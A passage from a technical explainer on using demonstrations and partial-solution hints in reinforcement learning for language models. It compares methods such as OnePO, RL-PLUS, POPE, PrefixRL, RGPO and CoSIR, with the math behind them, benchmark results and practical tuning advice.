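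To earn the second half of the reward, the model had to say that the drug is fictitious. No demonstration says this, so the model had to produce the remark itself before training could strengthen it. After supervised training, the model may have repeated the description so uniformly that every reply earned 0.5, leaving no differences to learn from. OnePO dropped the demonstration once a rollout had earned 0.5, and the model's replies apparently still varied enough that some expressed doubt. The test is strong evidence that an update can fail when rewards do not differ. Because it used only one prompt and one invented fact, it is weak evidence that a warm start generally prevents further progress.

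### The medical benchmark

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 medical tasks, half multiple-choice and half open-ended questions with a scoring guide. GPT-5 Chat wrote the demonstrations. They tested the results on HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians.

| Training | HealthBench | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| OnePO, complete | 65.4 | 39.1 |
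| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 63.6 | 37.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.8 | 25.2 |
| OnePO without rescaling | 57.3 | 30.7 |
| OnePO without retirement | 52.7 | 18.6 |
| OnePO without the floor | 49.1 | 16.7 |

Each incomplete version of OnePO scored lower overall than reinforcement learning without demonstrations, so mixing demonstrations in badly can be worse than not using them.

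The version without retirement scored almost the same as GPT-5 Chat (51.9), as would be expected if old demonstrations keep pulling the model towards GPT-5 Chat, which wrote them. Chen and colleagues also tried weaker rules, which kept a demonstration if it beat the mean rollout, or if it beat only the worst one. Progress stopped earlier as the rule got weaker.

The version without the floor is harder to interpret. Rescaling applies only to tokens below the floor, so setting the floor to zero also turns off rescaling. That leaves GRPO's ordinary ratio and clipping, which give an improbable token a full update at first, then stop it once its probability has risen 28% in a round. At that rate, a token's probability could still rise from 0.001 to one half in about 26 rounds. But this version also failed to learn about the invented drug in 100 steps, so the 28% ceiling is probably not the whole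 explanation.

The developers ran all of these tests themselves. The training reward for open questions came from a small grader that had learned from GPT-4.1's judgements, and GPT-4.1 also graded the final HealthBench answers, so training could have favoured answers that GPT-4.1 tends to score highly. When Chen and colleagues regraded the answers with GPT-5 Chat, a OnePO-trained model's gain over the ordinary Qwen3-8B was 23.3 points, close to the 21.3 points under GPT-4.1. The methods in the table shared the same reward, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the absolute scores.

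OnePO beat the warm start by 1.8 points with GPT-5 Chat's demonstrations and 2.7 with DeepSeek-V3.2's, much less than its lead over reinforcement learning alone. In preliminary tests on writing and law, OnePO also led on all four benchmarks, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. The largest model in the series, HuatuoGPT-3-27B, scored 71.4 on a benchmark of clinicians' tasks, compared with 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. But Chen and colleagues compared training methods only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the larger model's score doesn't show how much OnePO contributed.

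### Other ways to use demonstrations during the run

#### An imitation loss that fades

The trainer can keep the demonstrations out of the rollout group and add the supervised objective to the reinforcement objective with a weight $\lambda$:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x).$$

This avoids gradient starvation because the second term has no probability ratio. In the one-logit model, the logit moves at a speed of $(1-p)(p+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, raising $p$ from 0.0001 to 0.05 takes about 59 units of time, compared with 6.3 for a full supervised phase and 9,990 for reinforcement alone. The imitation term contributes more than reinforcement until $p$ exceeds $\lambda$.

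If the imitation term's weight $\lambda$ stays constant, the model keeps imitating after it has learned the behaviour. Yan and colleagues describe no schedule for reducing the weight, and their version was the worst method in their mathematics comparison. Its replies soon grew longer than the demonstrations. Reducing $\lambda$ during training should limit this damage, although their experiment didn't test it. The trainer can tie $\lambda$ to how often the behaviour appears in ordinary rollouts, lowering it once about half the groups contain a success. A schedule based only on the number of steps might remove the imitation term before the model has learned to ask.

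#### RL-PLUS and the averaged denominator

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, changed the denominator of the ratio to the average of the author's probability $\mu$ and the model's own earlier probability:

$$\rho = \frac{2p}{\mu + p_{\text{old}}}.$$

If the demonstration's author was nearly certain of a token, $\mu$ is close to 1 and the ratio is about $2p$ for a token the model finds improbable, so that token again gets little learning signal. Dong and colleagues instead treat $\mu$ as unknown and estimate it, token by token, as halfway between the model's own earlier probability and a uniform guess. The denominator then totals about $1.5\,p_{\text{old}}$, so the ratio starts near 1.33 and the factor $p$ disappears for all but the rarest tokens.

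They also multiply each demonstration token's advantage by $(1-p)$ raised to a fixed power, and they remove clipping. This weight never exceeds 1, so it works by shrinking the updates for tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, although they describe it as amplifying improbable tokens.

RL-PLUS averaged 53.4 on the six mathematics benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used, where LUFFY averaged 50.1. The scores may not be directly comparable. Dong and colleagues' figures for LUFFY, the warm start and ordinary GRPO match Yan and colleagues' exactly, so they probably reused them instead of rerunning the methods. Dong and colleagues also report testing at temperature 1, whereas Yan and colleagues used 0.6.

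The component tests have a similar problem. Removing the extra weight lowered the average from 53.4 to 50.9, which suggests the weight helps. The row for removing the averaged denominator, at 45.5, matches the plain GRPO results on every benchmark, so it seems to show training without demonstrations. Two runs with other denominators are more informative. Using only the model's earlier probability gave 41.7, and using only the author's gave 44.6. Both scores are below plain GRPO, which again suggests that the wrong ratio can make demonstrations harmful.

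Dong and colleagues observed that adding outside data directly made the model's output chaotic, whereas Yan and colleagues saw it become too predictable. The ratio may explain the difference. With a factor of $p$, training mostly strengthens tokens that are already likely. Without that factor or clipping, all the unlikely tokens cause large updates to the model at the same time.

#### Help only where the model is uncertain

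Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, don't use a finished demonstration. A stronger model helps to write some of the rollouts, mainly at tokens where the model being trained is uncertain. The next token comes from the mixture

$$(1-w)\,\pi_\theta + w\,\pi^*, \qquad w = \min(1,\, H/h),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the stronger model's distribution, $H$ is the entropy of the trained model's next-token distribution, and $h$ is a threshold taken from the entropies in the batch. Where the model is confident, it mostly writes its own text, so the rollout keeps its usual style and can take many different paths.

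A guided rollout affects training only if it scores above the average of the model's ordinary rollouts. Otherwise its advantage is zero, so the model isn't penalized for a mistake the helper may have caused. The weight on guided rollouts also decays during training. Jiang and colleagues report consistent gains on six mathematics benchmarks. The method needs the stronger model's full probabilities and a shared vocabulary, which rules out many closed models and all human writers. It must also run both models during sampling, although the smaller one can draft several tokens for the larger one to check at once.

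Weighting the stronger model by the trained model's uncertainty helps little when the trained model is confident in a reply that lacks the desired habit. Suppose the trained model starts its laptop reply with "Here" 99.9% of the time and with a question 0.1% of the time. The entropy is about 0.008, so with a threshold of 1, the stronger model gets a weight of 0.008. Even if the stronger model always asks a question, the chance of a question rises only to about 0.9%. If the trained model instead spreads its probability over many ways of starting a list, the entropy may exceed the threshold, and the stronger model then chooses the first word. A trainer can check which case applies before the run by measuring the entropy at the token where the demonstration departs from the trained model's usual reply.

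#### Demonstrations in the model's own words

The trainer can also show the model a demonstration, ask it to rewrite the reply in its own words, and then delete the original and the instruction. If the rewritten reply still passes the grader, it replaces the original as the demonstration. It contains fewer words that are unlikely only because they reflect someone else's style, so less of the training goes into copying that style.

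Rewriting doesn't fix gradient starvation. If the model almost never starts a question under its ordinary prompt, the first word of a rewritten question is still improbable under that prompt. Rewriting therefore works best with supervised training or with corrections like those in OnePO. In long solutions, a model that doesn't understand a step may also drop or garble it while keeping the correct final answer, and a grader that checks only the answer would pass the reply.

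A result from Chen and colleagues suggests that demonstrations from a source close to the model can be good enough. When they replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 as the source of demonstrations with Qwen3-8B, the finished chat version of the base model they were training, the HealthBench score fell only from 67.2 to 66.0. They did not test rewritten demonstrations, but the result makes using the strongest possible model to write demonstrations seem less important.

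### Settings and symptoms

It is usually better to try a short warm start first, because it is simpler and the trainer can measure the behaviour before starting reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy training makes more sense when fine-tuning damages other abilities, when the model goes back to guessing early in the run, or when the model needs demonstrations for different prompts at different times.

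Demonstrations raise the average reward in the logs. A group of seven guesses and one demonstration averages 0.125 even though the model never asked a question, so the trainer should plot the reward of the model's own rollouts separately. It also helps to record the share of demonstrations still in use and the log-probability of the demonstration's least likely tokens, especially the first word of the question in the laptop assistant's case.

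| Setting | Reasonable start | Symptom of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations per group | One in eight | With too many, few rollouts remain to compare, and replies begin to copy the demonstrations |
| Update for improbable tokens | Full strength, as in OnePO | If too weak, common words in the demonstration become likelier but the decisive token doesn't |
| Probability floor | 0.1 | If too low, the decisive token rises slowly; if too high, replies drift towards the author's style |
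| Clipping of demonstration tokens | Starts just above the floor | If too tight, improbable tokens gain only a little each round; with none, output may become chaotic |
| Retirement | When the best rollout matches the demonstration | If too late, reward levels off near the demonstrations' own score |
| Imitation weight, if used | 0.1, falling as successes appear | If it falls too early, the behaviour disappears again; if too late, replies grow long and uniform |
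| Grader | The same for demonstrations and rollouts | If it rejects good demonstrations, they never get a positive advantage |

The evidence is strongest for the floor. Chen and colleagues' HealthBench score was 58.3 with a floor of 0.01, 64.8 with 0.05, 65.4 with 0.1, 62.1 with 0.2 and 60.2 with 0.5. Yan and colleagues tested five values of LUFFY's $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and also found 0.1 best. For other models, 0.1 is a sensible starting value, but it needs a short trial run because both results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

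If the grader wrongly passes one guess in a group, OnePO drops the demonstration from that update too early and trains the model on the guess instead. If demonstrations are being dropped while the decisive token stays improbable, the trainer should read the rollouts that replaced them before changing any settings.

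## Starting rollouts from part of a demonstration

A trainer can give the model the opening of a demonstrated solution, or some other hint, and have it write the rest. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the model's own text if the result earns a reward. The model is never trained to imitate the hint, which avoids both gradient starvation and a forced change of style.

Suppose the laptop assistant writes short notes before it replies, and asks about the budget in one reply out of 10,000. The trainer then begins the assistant's notes with "The user has given no budget", and the assistant asks in 20% of replies. The average number of successes in a group of 16 rollouts rises from 0.0016 to 3.2, and the chance that the group contains both successes and failures rises from 0.16% to 97%.

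However, users' requests don't include the note. Suppose the assistant asks only when it has written that note. It must then write the note unaided in one reply out of 2,000, since $0.0005 \times 0.2 = 0.0001$. Guided training could raise the 0.2 to 1, but if the note stays as rare, the assistant will still ask in only 0.05% of replies. That is a fivefold improvement, but a group of 16 would still contain only 0.008 successes on average. For a larger gain, training on the text that follows the note must also make the note itself more common.

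The choice of hint matters for the same reason. If the assistant replies without notes and the trainer supplies the words "What is your", almost every rollout will complete the question and earn a reward of 1. The group then has no contrast in rewards, and the trainer has already made the one decision the model gets wrong. An instruction such as "check what the user has left out" leaves that decision to the model.

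### Guided mathematics problems in POPE

*POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration) applied this idea to competition mathematics with the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A problem counted as hard if the model failed all 128 attempts, with up to 32,768 tokens per attempt. The high token limit excluded problems that the model could solve, but only with a long response.

Success on the 256 hard problems was rare but possible. In a retest, the starting model solved 0.57% of them with one try. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts. With eight rollouts per problem, one pass through the set would give ordinary reinforcement learning about a dozen successes to reinforce, or fewer if the shorter token limit used in training cut some off.

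To make a guided version of each problem, the researchers took a solution written by a person or a stronger model and gave the model openings of different lengths from it. They kept the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The guided prompt contained the problem, the partial solution and an instruction to study it and continue. Training used equal numbers of guided and unguided prompts, and every rollout came from the model itself.

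The table gives success rates without guidance, in percent. HMMT 2025 is a mathematics competition that was not part of the training data.

| Training problems | Guided versions added | Hard set, 1 try | Hard set, 16 tries | HMMT 2025, 1 try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | No | 0.57 | 7.42 | 29.06 |
| Hard | No | 13.55 | 32.89 | 31.04 |
| Hard | Yes | 15.50 | 42.53 | 37.81 |
| Hard and 256 easy | No | 8.22 | 23.81 | 37.19 |
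| Hard and 256 easy | Yes | 14.32 | 38.93 | 38.12 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | No | 2.24 | 25.12 | 37.03 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | Yes | 13.98 | 36.42 | 40.45 |

When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance added just two points to single-try success but almost ten with 16 tries. Guidance helped much more when the training set also contained easy problems, as most real training sets do. The HMMT results are better evidence of general skill than the hard-set scores, which come from problems the model trained on.

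#### Why easy problems lowered the ceiling

The starting model solved the easy problems about 30% of the time. Adding them to training sped up early progress on the hard problems, but performance on those then levelled off lower than with training on hard problems alone. *POPE* attributes this to ray interference, the effect Schaul and colleagues described, in which progress on some problems holds back progress on others that share the same weights.

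A smaller share of the training batch is unlikely to be the whole cause, though it may contribute. If training draws evenly from all prompts, unguided hard problems make up about a fifth of the mixture with 1,000 easy problems. Adding the guided versions lowers that share to about a sixth, yet the success rate rises from 2.24% to 13.98%.

The researchers also trained on a single hard problem paired with a single easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard problem. For a related easy problem, the paper reports a slight speed-up in the text but a slowdown in a figure caption. Easy graphs helped Prakash and Buvanesh's model only when they exercised the skill needed for the hard graphs, and general mathematics problems may seldom share skills in this way.

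Other remedies did no better. Looser clipping and a bonus for varied output both made the model's output increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Training for pass@k gave worse results as $k$ grew, although it had worked on visual puzzles.

#### Why the supervised warm start failed

The researchers tried two kinds of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Training on complete reference solutions gave a single-try success rate of 2.0% on the hard set. It also lowered the score on another competition, AIME 2025, from the starting model's 48.1% to 33.9%. Training on the short openings that POPE used, followed by the model's own successful completions, gave 5.1% on the hard set. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a warm start reached 13.6%.

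*POPE* explains the failure in terms of entropy, a measure of how much the model's next-token choices vary. Long supervised training made the model memorise the solutions, so its rollouts became too similar to explore. Stopping that training early left it unable to write reliably in either its old style or the new one. It's unclear whether the reported scores include the later reinforcement learning. In a separate test, though, reinforcement learning after a warm start made virtually no more hard problems solvable than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

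This is a useful warning for models that already reason well, since human solutions are usually much shorter than a model's own reasoning and leave out the false starts. It is weaker evidence against using a brief warm start to teach a simple missing habit, such as asking a question, where the trainer can check how often the model does it and stop early.

### Reusing old successes in PrefixRL

A trainer may not need solutions from another source. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took their hints from the model's own earlier successes, a method they call PrefixRL.

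They chose 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B, already fine-tuned on long reasoning, had failed 512 times. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each. They took three openings from each solution, ending at random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems together with the 1,000 originals. They masked the gradient on the openings, so only the tokens that the current model wrote affected the update.

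Finding one success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, or 2,000 if the model succeeds once in 2,000 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about that many attempts for its first success and for each further one until $p$ rises. PrefixRL searches for one solution and then starts many rollouts from it. When even one success would take too many attempts, the solution has to come from another source.

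#### Compute savings and the comparison with LUFFY

PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute of the strongest alternative, supervised training on the saved solutions followed by reinforcement learning. This count includes the compute used to find the solutions. With equal compute, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was 45 points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen3-4B. Part of the reduction in compute came from shorter rollouts. Because the model did not have to write the openings, PrefixRL sampled less than half as many tokens per batch as ordinary reinforcement learning.

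Setlur and colleagues also compared PrefixRL with LUFFY, which trains on whole demonstrations placed among the model's rollouts. On three held-out mathematics benchmarks, PrefixRL led LUFFY and the other baselines by more than ten points, whether the model had one try at each problem or as many as 64. *POPE* doesn't include this comparison because training with LUFFY was unstable on the human-written solutions *POPE* uses.

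Llama learned about as well when the openings came from Qwen's solutions as when they came from its own, and Qwen's solutions took less compute to collect. A trainer who already has another model's correct solutions can therefore skip the compute-heavy search for correct solutions from the model being trained.

#### What the theory guarantees

Setlur and colleagues address the risk that training on altered problems will hurt the model on the originals. They prove that any policy that does best on the mixture of original and altered problems also does best on the originals, provided that every saved solution is correct and that some optimal policy could reproduce them all.

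They also bound how far a version of PrefixRL can fall short of the best policy after $T$ updates with $N$ completions each:

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}\right).$$

The KL term measures how much the policy behind the saved solutions, $\mu$, differs from the starting model, $\pi_0$. The second term covers errors in estimating future reward. In it, $\mathcal F$ is the set of estimators considered and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. If $\mu$ is the starting model restricted to its successes, the KL term is $\log(1/p)$. Lowering $p$ from one in 10,000 to one in a million raises the KL term from 9.2 to 13.8, so keeping the first term of the bound constant takes only 50% more updates.

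The bound leaves out the number of samples needed to find the solutions, which still grows as $1/p$. It also applies to an algorithm with a trained estimator of future reward, whereas the experiments used plain REINFORCE with a group average.

### How the skill reaches the plain prompt

*POPE* proposes an explanation for why training on guided prompts can help when the hint is absent. Some partial solutions bring the model to a point where it can finish the problem. Guided rollouts take the model to such points, and rewards teach it how to continue from them. Without a hint, the model then only has to reach a similar point to succeed.

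Reaching one may still be difficult, as it was for the assistant that almost never wrote the note. *POPE* argues that long reasoning makes reaching one easier, because a reasoning model often restates the problem, checks earlier steps and goes back and tries something else. When it does this in a guided rollout, it passes through positions it could also have reached without help, and rewards strengthen its behaviour there too.

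To test this account, the researchers changed the instruction in the guided prompt, telling the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the hint. Success on guided problems rose, but success within 32 tries on unguided problems fell. In one example, the model trained with the original instruction reused some ideas from the hint when it later solved the problem unaided, while the other model took a different approach.

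The result fits the account, but the instruction changed more than how often the model went back. The model also learned to start replies in the middle of a solution, which is of little use when the prompt doesn't contain one. The researchers did not directly measure how much the guided and unguided reasoning overlapped. This is suggestive evidence from one change of instruction in one small model.

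Setlur and colleagues found the same transfer even when they trained only on prefixed problems. Success improved first at prefix lengths close to those used in training, then at shorter ones, and finally with no prefix. When every training prefix was very long, improvement without a prefix was much slower and took up to 800 steps to become measurable.

They doubt that the model just joins its own beginning to an ending it has learned. For one problem, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the untrained model used it in about 90% of its guided replies. During training, the model used the theorem less often and turned more often to a strategy that had appeared in under 2% of replies. The same shift occurred in the opening text of unguided replies, which training had never rewarded directly. This suggests that the updates changed the model's general approach to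 the problem through its shared weights.

Relatedness also seems to matter here. Setlur and colleagues trained the model to solve one problem with a related problem and its solution in the prompt. Its success rate within four tries rose to 63% on the target problem, and to 60% on the related problem when that problem was given alone. Ordinary training on the target problem reached only 18%. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit. These tests covered only a few problems, so they show that strong transfer is possible but not how common it is.

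### Removing the hint before the update

The trainer can avoid relying on this kind of transfer by generating a reply with the hint and then training on that reply with the hint removed. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, RGPO, in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*.

The model first attempts each problem without help, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains on these attempts. If the model failed the problem in the previous pass through the data, it also makes guided attempts, with a prompt that contains part of a reference solution, an earlier answer and the grader's feedback. A guided attempt is kept only if it scores higher than every unguided attempt at the same problem. Supervised training then makes the kept attempt more likely after the original prompt.

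For the laptop assistant, this means training on "What is your budget?" as a reply to "recommend a laptop". The update to the question's first word is not multiplied by $p$, although RGPO multiplies the whole supervised term by a small weight. RGPO collects these replies throughout the run, but only for prompts that the model is failing.

#### When guidance finds more successes

Suppose the model makes $K$ unguided attempts with success probability $p$ and $K_g$ guided ones with success probability $s$. The probability of finding at least one success is

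$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g},$$

compared with $1-(1-p)^{K+K_g}$ if all attempts are unguided. Guidance therefore gives a better chance exactly when $s > p$. With $p = 0.0001$, $s = 0.2$ and eight attempts of each kind, the chance is 83%, compared with 0.16% for 16 unguided attempts.

The formula assumes that the guided attempts are independent and share the same success probability. It also covers only finding a success, not whether the model can learn from it. For example, a hint that gives away the final answer would make $s$ almost 1, but the resulting reply may be useless for training.

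#### Escaping from a small probability

Phan and colleagues also prove that RGPO's expected time to reach a chosen success rate grows as $\log(1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the starting probability of success. Ordinary GRPO with $b$ attempts per visit to a prompt needs at least $1/(bp_0)$ visits, because the model does not change until its first success.

This example assumes four unguided and four guided attempts per visit, a guided success rate of 20% once two parts of the hint are visible, and a target of 10% unaided success. It also assumes that the learning rate times the weight on the supervised term is 1. The proof then gives the following bounds.

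| Starting probability | RGPO, at most | GRPO, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 144 visits | 1,250 visits |
| 0.000001 | 234 visits | 125,000 visits |

With smaller supervised steps, RGPO would take proportionally longer, but the GRPO bound would not change. Phan and colleagues tried weights between 0.0001 and 0.01, so RGPO's advantage may appear only when $p_0$ is much smaller than in this example.

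The theorem describes a model with one prompt, two possible replies and one logit. Only one reply is correct, and every successful guided attempt produces it, so training on that attempt directly raises $p$, the probability being measured. There are no other prompts whose training could undo the gain, and no update lowers $p$. The theorem also requires sufficiently strong hints to succeed with at least some fixed probability.

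A real model can succeed in many ways, and the guided reply may be unlike anything it would write alone. Phan and colleagues prove a separate result for this case. Let $D$ be the KL divergence of the accepted replies from the model's unaided successes. Supervised training is guaranteed to raise $p$ if it lowers the loss on the accepted replies by more than the starting value of $D$. If the loss falls by less, the model may learn the wording of the accepted replies while its other ways of succeeding become less common.

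#### Results with a three-billion-parameter model

Phan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on four mathematics benchmarks without giving it hints. The model averaged 26.8% when trained with RGPO, compared with 19.7% with GRPO and 21.8% with the best earlier hint-based method.

Some of the gain may come from better formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the model's first reply has the correct answer, 36, but fails because the answer is not in the required box. The guided reply adds the box and passes, although it keeps a confused argument about perfect numbers. Training then reinforces the confused argument along with the format. A grader that checks only the final answer cannot prevent this, so the trainer should read a sample of accepted replies.

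### When the model comes to need the hint

The main danger of all these methods is hint dependence, in which the model learns to succeed with the hint but not without it. Training reward still rises quickly, so the problem does not show up in an ordinary training log.

When Phan and colleagues deliberately showed the model the complete hint throughout training, guided reward rose almost at once, but validation performance without hints stayed poor. The replies also became extremely short, because the model could copy the answer and skip the reasoning. A sudden drop in reply length and a growing gap between guided and unguided success are therefore both warning signs.

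They also built a simulation in which hard problems require four difficult decisions, each with 16 options. The reference solution is wrong about three of the eight types of difficult decision. When shown in full, it also reveals the final answer, which is one of 100 possibilities. The table gives the percent accuracy on hard problems without hints.

| Training | Problems used in training | New problems |
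|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with the full hint always visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with an added update on hinted prompts | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GRPO with supervised training on the reference | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| RGPO with the full hint always visible | 71.2 | 1.0 |
| RGPO | 99.5 | 99.5 |

With the full hint always visible, GRPO ended at the 1% expected from guessing. RGPO with the full hint gave a more misleading result. The model solved 71.2% of its training problems without the hint but only 1% of new ones, because it had memorised the answers. Testing without the hint is therefore not enough if the test reuses the training problems.

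The poor result for updates on hinted prompts doesn't contradict POPE or PrefixRL. The simulated run had only 48 updates, and the simulated policy could not revisit earlier steps, an ability that *POPE* describes as important for transfer.

#### Withdrawing help on a schedule

*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PieceHint, which gives the model selected steps of a reference solution as hints and gradually removes them. A stronger model divides each solution into steps and scores them by how original, difficult and important they are. The trainer provides the highest-scoring steps, with more steps for harder problems. After the model has trained on a problem a fixed number of times, the trainer removes the least valuable hint, and repeats this until none is left.

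This guarantees that the model eventually practises without help, but the schedule doesn't depend on whether the model is ready. It can remove a problem's last hint while the model still fails every unguided attempt, and the model then learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Fang and colleagues largely avoid this by dropping problems that the starting model never solves, so their results don't show whether the method can introduce a missing behaviour.

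In tests without hints, the three small models scored on average 5.8 to 9.3 points higher across six mathematics benchmarks than they had before this training. The gains therefore include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have added.

RGPO instead adjusts each problem's hint according to unguided success. After each pass, it adds one part of the solution if every unguided attempt failed and removes one part if any succeeded. With four attempts, the hint tends to shrink once $p$ exceeds about 16%. Unlike PieceHint, RGPO lengthens the hint if the model starts failing again.

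#### Giving agents the fewest actions that work

Agents that search the web or operate software must take long sequences of actions, and records of such actions often exist without the reasoning behind them. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used these records as hints.

The agent first attempts each task several times without help. The trainer adds the first few recorded actions to the prompt as a suggested plan only if all of these attempts fail. A binary search then looks for the smallest number of actions that produces a success. The search assumes that more guidance never lowers the chance of success. Even if that is true, an unlucky group of attempts can make it choose more actions than necessary.

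Training then credits the guided rollouts to the unguided prompt. Each token's probability ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid\text{prompt, hint})}.$$

This can bring back gradient starvation. If the model starts a question with probability 0.0001 without a hint and 0.2 with one, the ratio is 0.0005, and the token gets almost no update. Ji and colleagues argue that minimal guidance keeps the model's distributions with and without the hint close. But in their measurements, the hint changed the model's logits most at the steps where the unguided agent was failing, which are the ones it most needs to learn.

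The method still worked well on search tasks. With Qwen3-4B, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 10.7 points on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and by 19 points on XBench. It performed about as well as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. This may be because most of the important tokens were only moderately unlikely without the hint, or because the agent also learned from unguided successes once they became possible.

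#### Testing without help

A trainer should measure unguided success throughout the run, on prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the hints. The test should use the prompt that users will send and the sampling settings planned for deployment. If the laptop assistant never asks about a missing fact in 3,200 replies to new requests, its average $p$ is probably still below 0.1%, even if it often asks when given a hint.

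The fairest comparison is with an ordinary reinforcement learning run that uses as much compute as the guided method does in total, including the compute for finding solutions, choosing hints and generating guided replies. If the model succeeds more often with hints but not without them, the trainer should shorten the hints or train on the guided replies under the original prompt. Once the behaviour appears regularly in groups of unguided replies, the trainer can remove the hints and check that the behaviour persists through further training.

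## Asking, abstaining and admitting error

In mathematics, a habit such as backtracking matters only because it leads to correct answers. Developers want some other behaviours for their own sake, such as asking when the model lacks a fact, keeping quiet when it has nothing useful to add, and admitting its mistakes. A trainer can reward these behaviours directly, but even an exactly right reward has no effect on a behaviour that appears in no rollout.

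### What a question is worth

CoSIR, Chen and colleagues' method for making models request facts from teammates, combines a reward for useful questions with demonstrations of them. In its training game, one model plays every agent in a team of two to four. A table rates four options on five attributes, with −1 for poor, 0 for average and +1 for good. The team has to find the option with the highest total, but each agent sees only part of the table. On its turn, an agent can report ratings it knows and ask for one it doesn't.

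A program calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings an agent has. To value a request, it supposes that the teammate who holds the rating reveals it truthfully to everyone, and measures how much more probable the correct option would become:

$$r_{\text{ask}} = P_{\text{next}}\cdot \min\Big\{2,\;\delta\Big[\sum_{j\neq q}\log_2\frac{P_j^{\text{after}}}{P_j^{\text{before}}}\Big]_+\Big\}.$$

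The sum covers every agent $j$ except the holder $q$, and $P_j$ is the probability of the correct option given what agent $j$ knows. The bracket turns negative totals into zero. The factor $\delta$ is 0.3 if the asker has already heard a report of that rating and 1 otherwise, and $P_{\text{next}}$ is the chance that the holder will get another turn. If the answer would raise $P_j$ from 1/4 to 1/2 for two agents, each gains one bit. The request then earns 2 if the holder is certain to speak again, and 1 if the chance is 1/2.

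The program sets this reward when the agent asks, so the agent is rewarded for a good question even if the teammate ignores it. Asking for a rating the agent already has earns nothing and incurs a 0.1 penalty. One flaw is that a sensible question can also earn nothing if the best option has a poor rating on the attribute in question, because the truthful answer makes that option look worse for the moment.

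A trainer could score the laptop assistant's questions the same way, using simulated users with hidden budgets. If knowing the budget would raise the chance of recommending the right laptop from 1/4 to 1/2, asking about it would earn one bit. Asking about a colour that doesn't affect the choice would earn nothing. This would discourage irrelevant questions, which made up most of those asked in PersonaCUABench.

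### Two demonstrations beside 16 rollouts

At each turn, the model writes 16 candidate messages. If none of them makes a request, training on them cannot reinforce asking, although they can still earn rewards for the ratings they report. Chen and colleagues therefore add at most two demonstrations whenever the program finds that a request is the best available move.

A frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B rewrites the first usable message as little as possible so that it makes the request. It gets four attempts, and fixed templates supply two more candidates. A parser removes any that don't express the request, and CoSIR keeps the two most probable under the current model. Chen and colleagues don't explain this choice, but it probably reduces how much of the update goes into unfamiliar wording. CoSIR then trains on these messages under the agents' ordinary prompt, without the rewriting instruction.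 The conversation always continues with one of the 16 rollouts, never with a demonstration.

A demonstration's advantage is its score minus the average score of the 16 rollouts, capped at 0.5. Suppose making a request adds 2 to the score. If no rollout makes the request, the demonstration's advantage would be 2, but the cap reduces it to 0.5. If one rollout makes it, that rollout's advantage is 1.875, almost four times as much. The model's own requests therefore count for more than the demonstrations as soon as they appear. The demonstration's advantage stays at the cap until 12 of the 16 rollouts make the request, and reaches zero when all of them do.

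CoSIR also avoids gradient starvation at the start of each round. It divides a demonstration token's current probability by the probability the model gave it when the round began, so the ratio starts at 1. For a token with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 0.5, the first update to the logit is about 0.5, compared with 0.0005 if the denominator were fixed at 1.

Clipping soon limits the gain, because a token's own term stops raising its probability once the ratio of new to old probability reaches 1.28. Training had only three rounds, so a token that rose exactly to the limit each time would only about double in probability, for example from 0.001 to 0.0021. Actual growth can be faster, since clipping doesn't strictly enforce the limit. Chen and colleagues also sample at a temperature of 1.2, which makes a one-token choice with a probability of 0.001 about three times as common in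 the rollouts. The design is therefore better suited to questions the model rarely asks than to ones it practically never asks.

Chen and colleagues don't report how rarely the models asked questions at the start. They also didn't run a version without demonstrations, so the experiment can't show that the demonstrations were necessary.

### Transfer from the rating game

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven other tasks, including choosing a warehouse from facts divided among four agents and answering questions whose evidence lay in separate documents. The table gives the average of the seven scores, each out of 100. The middle column shows models trained on the same games with the same kind of demonstrations, but rewarded only for the team's final result.

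| Model | Before training | Reward for final result | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

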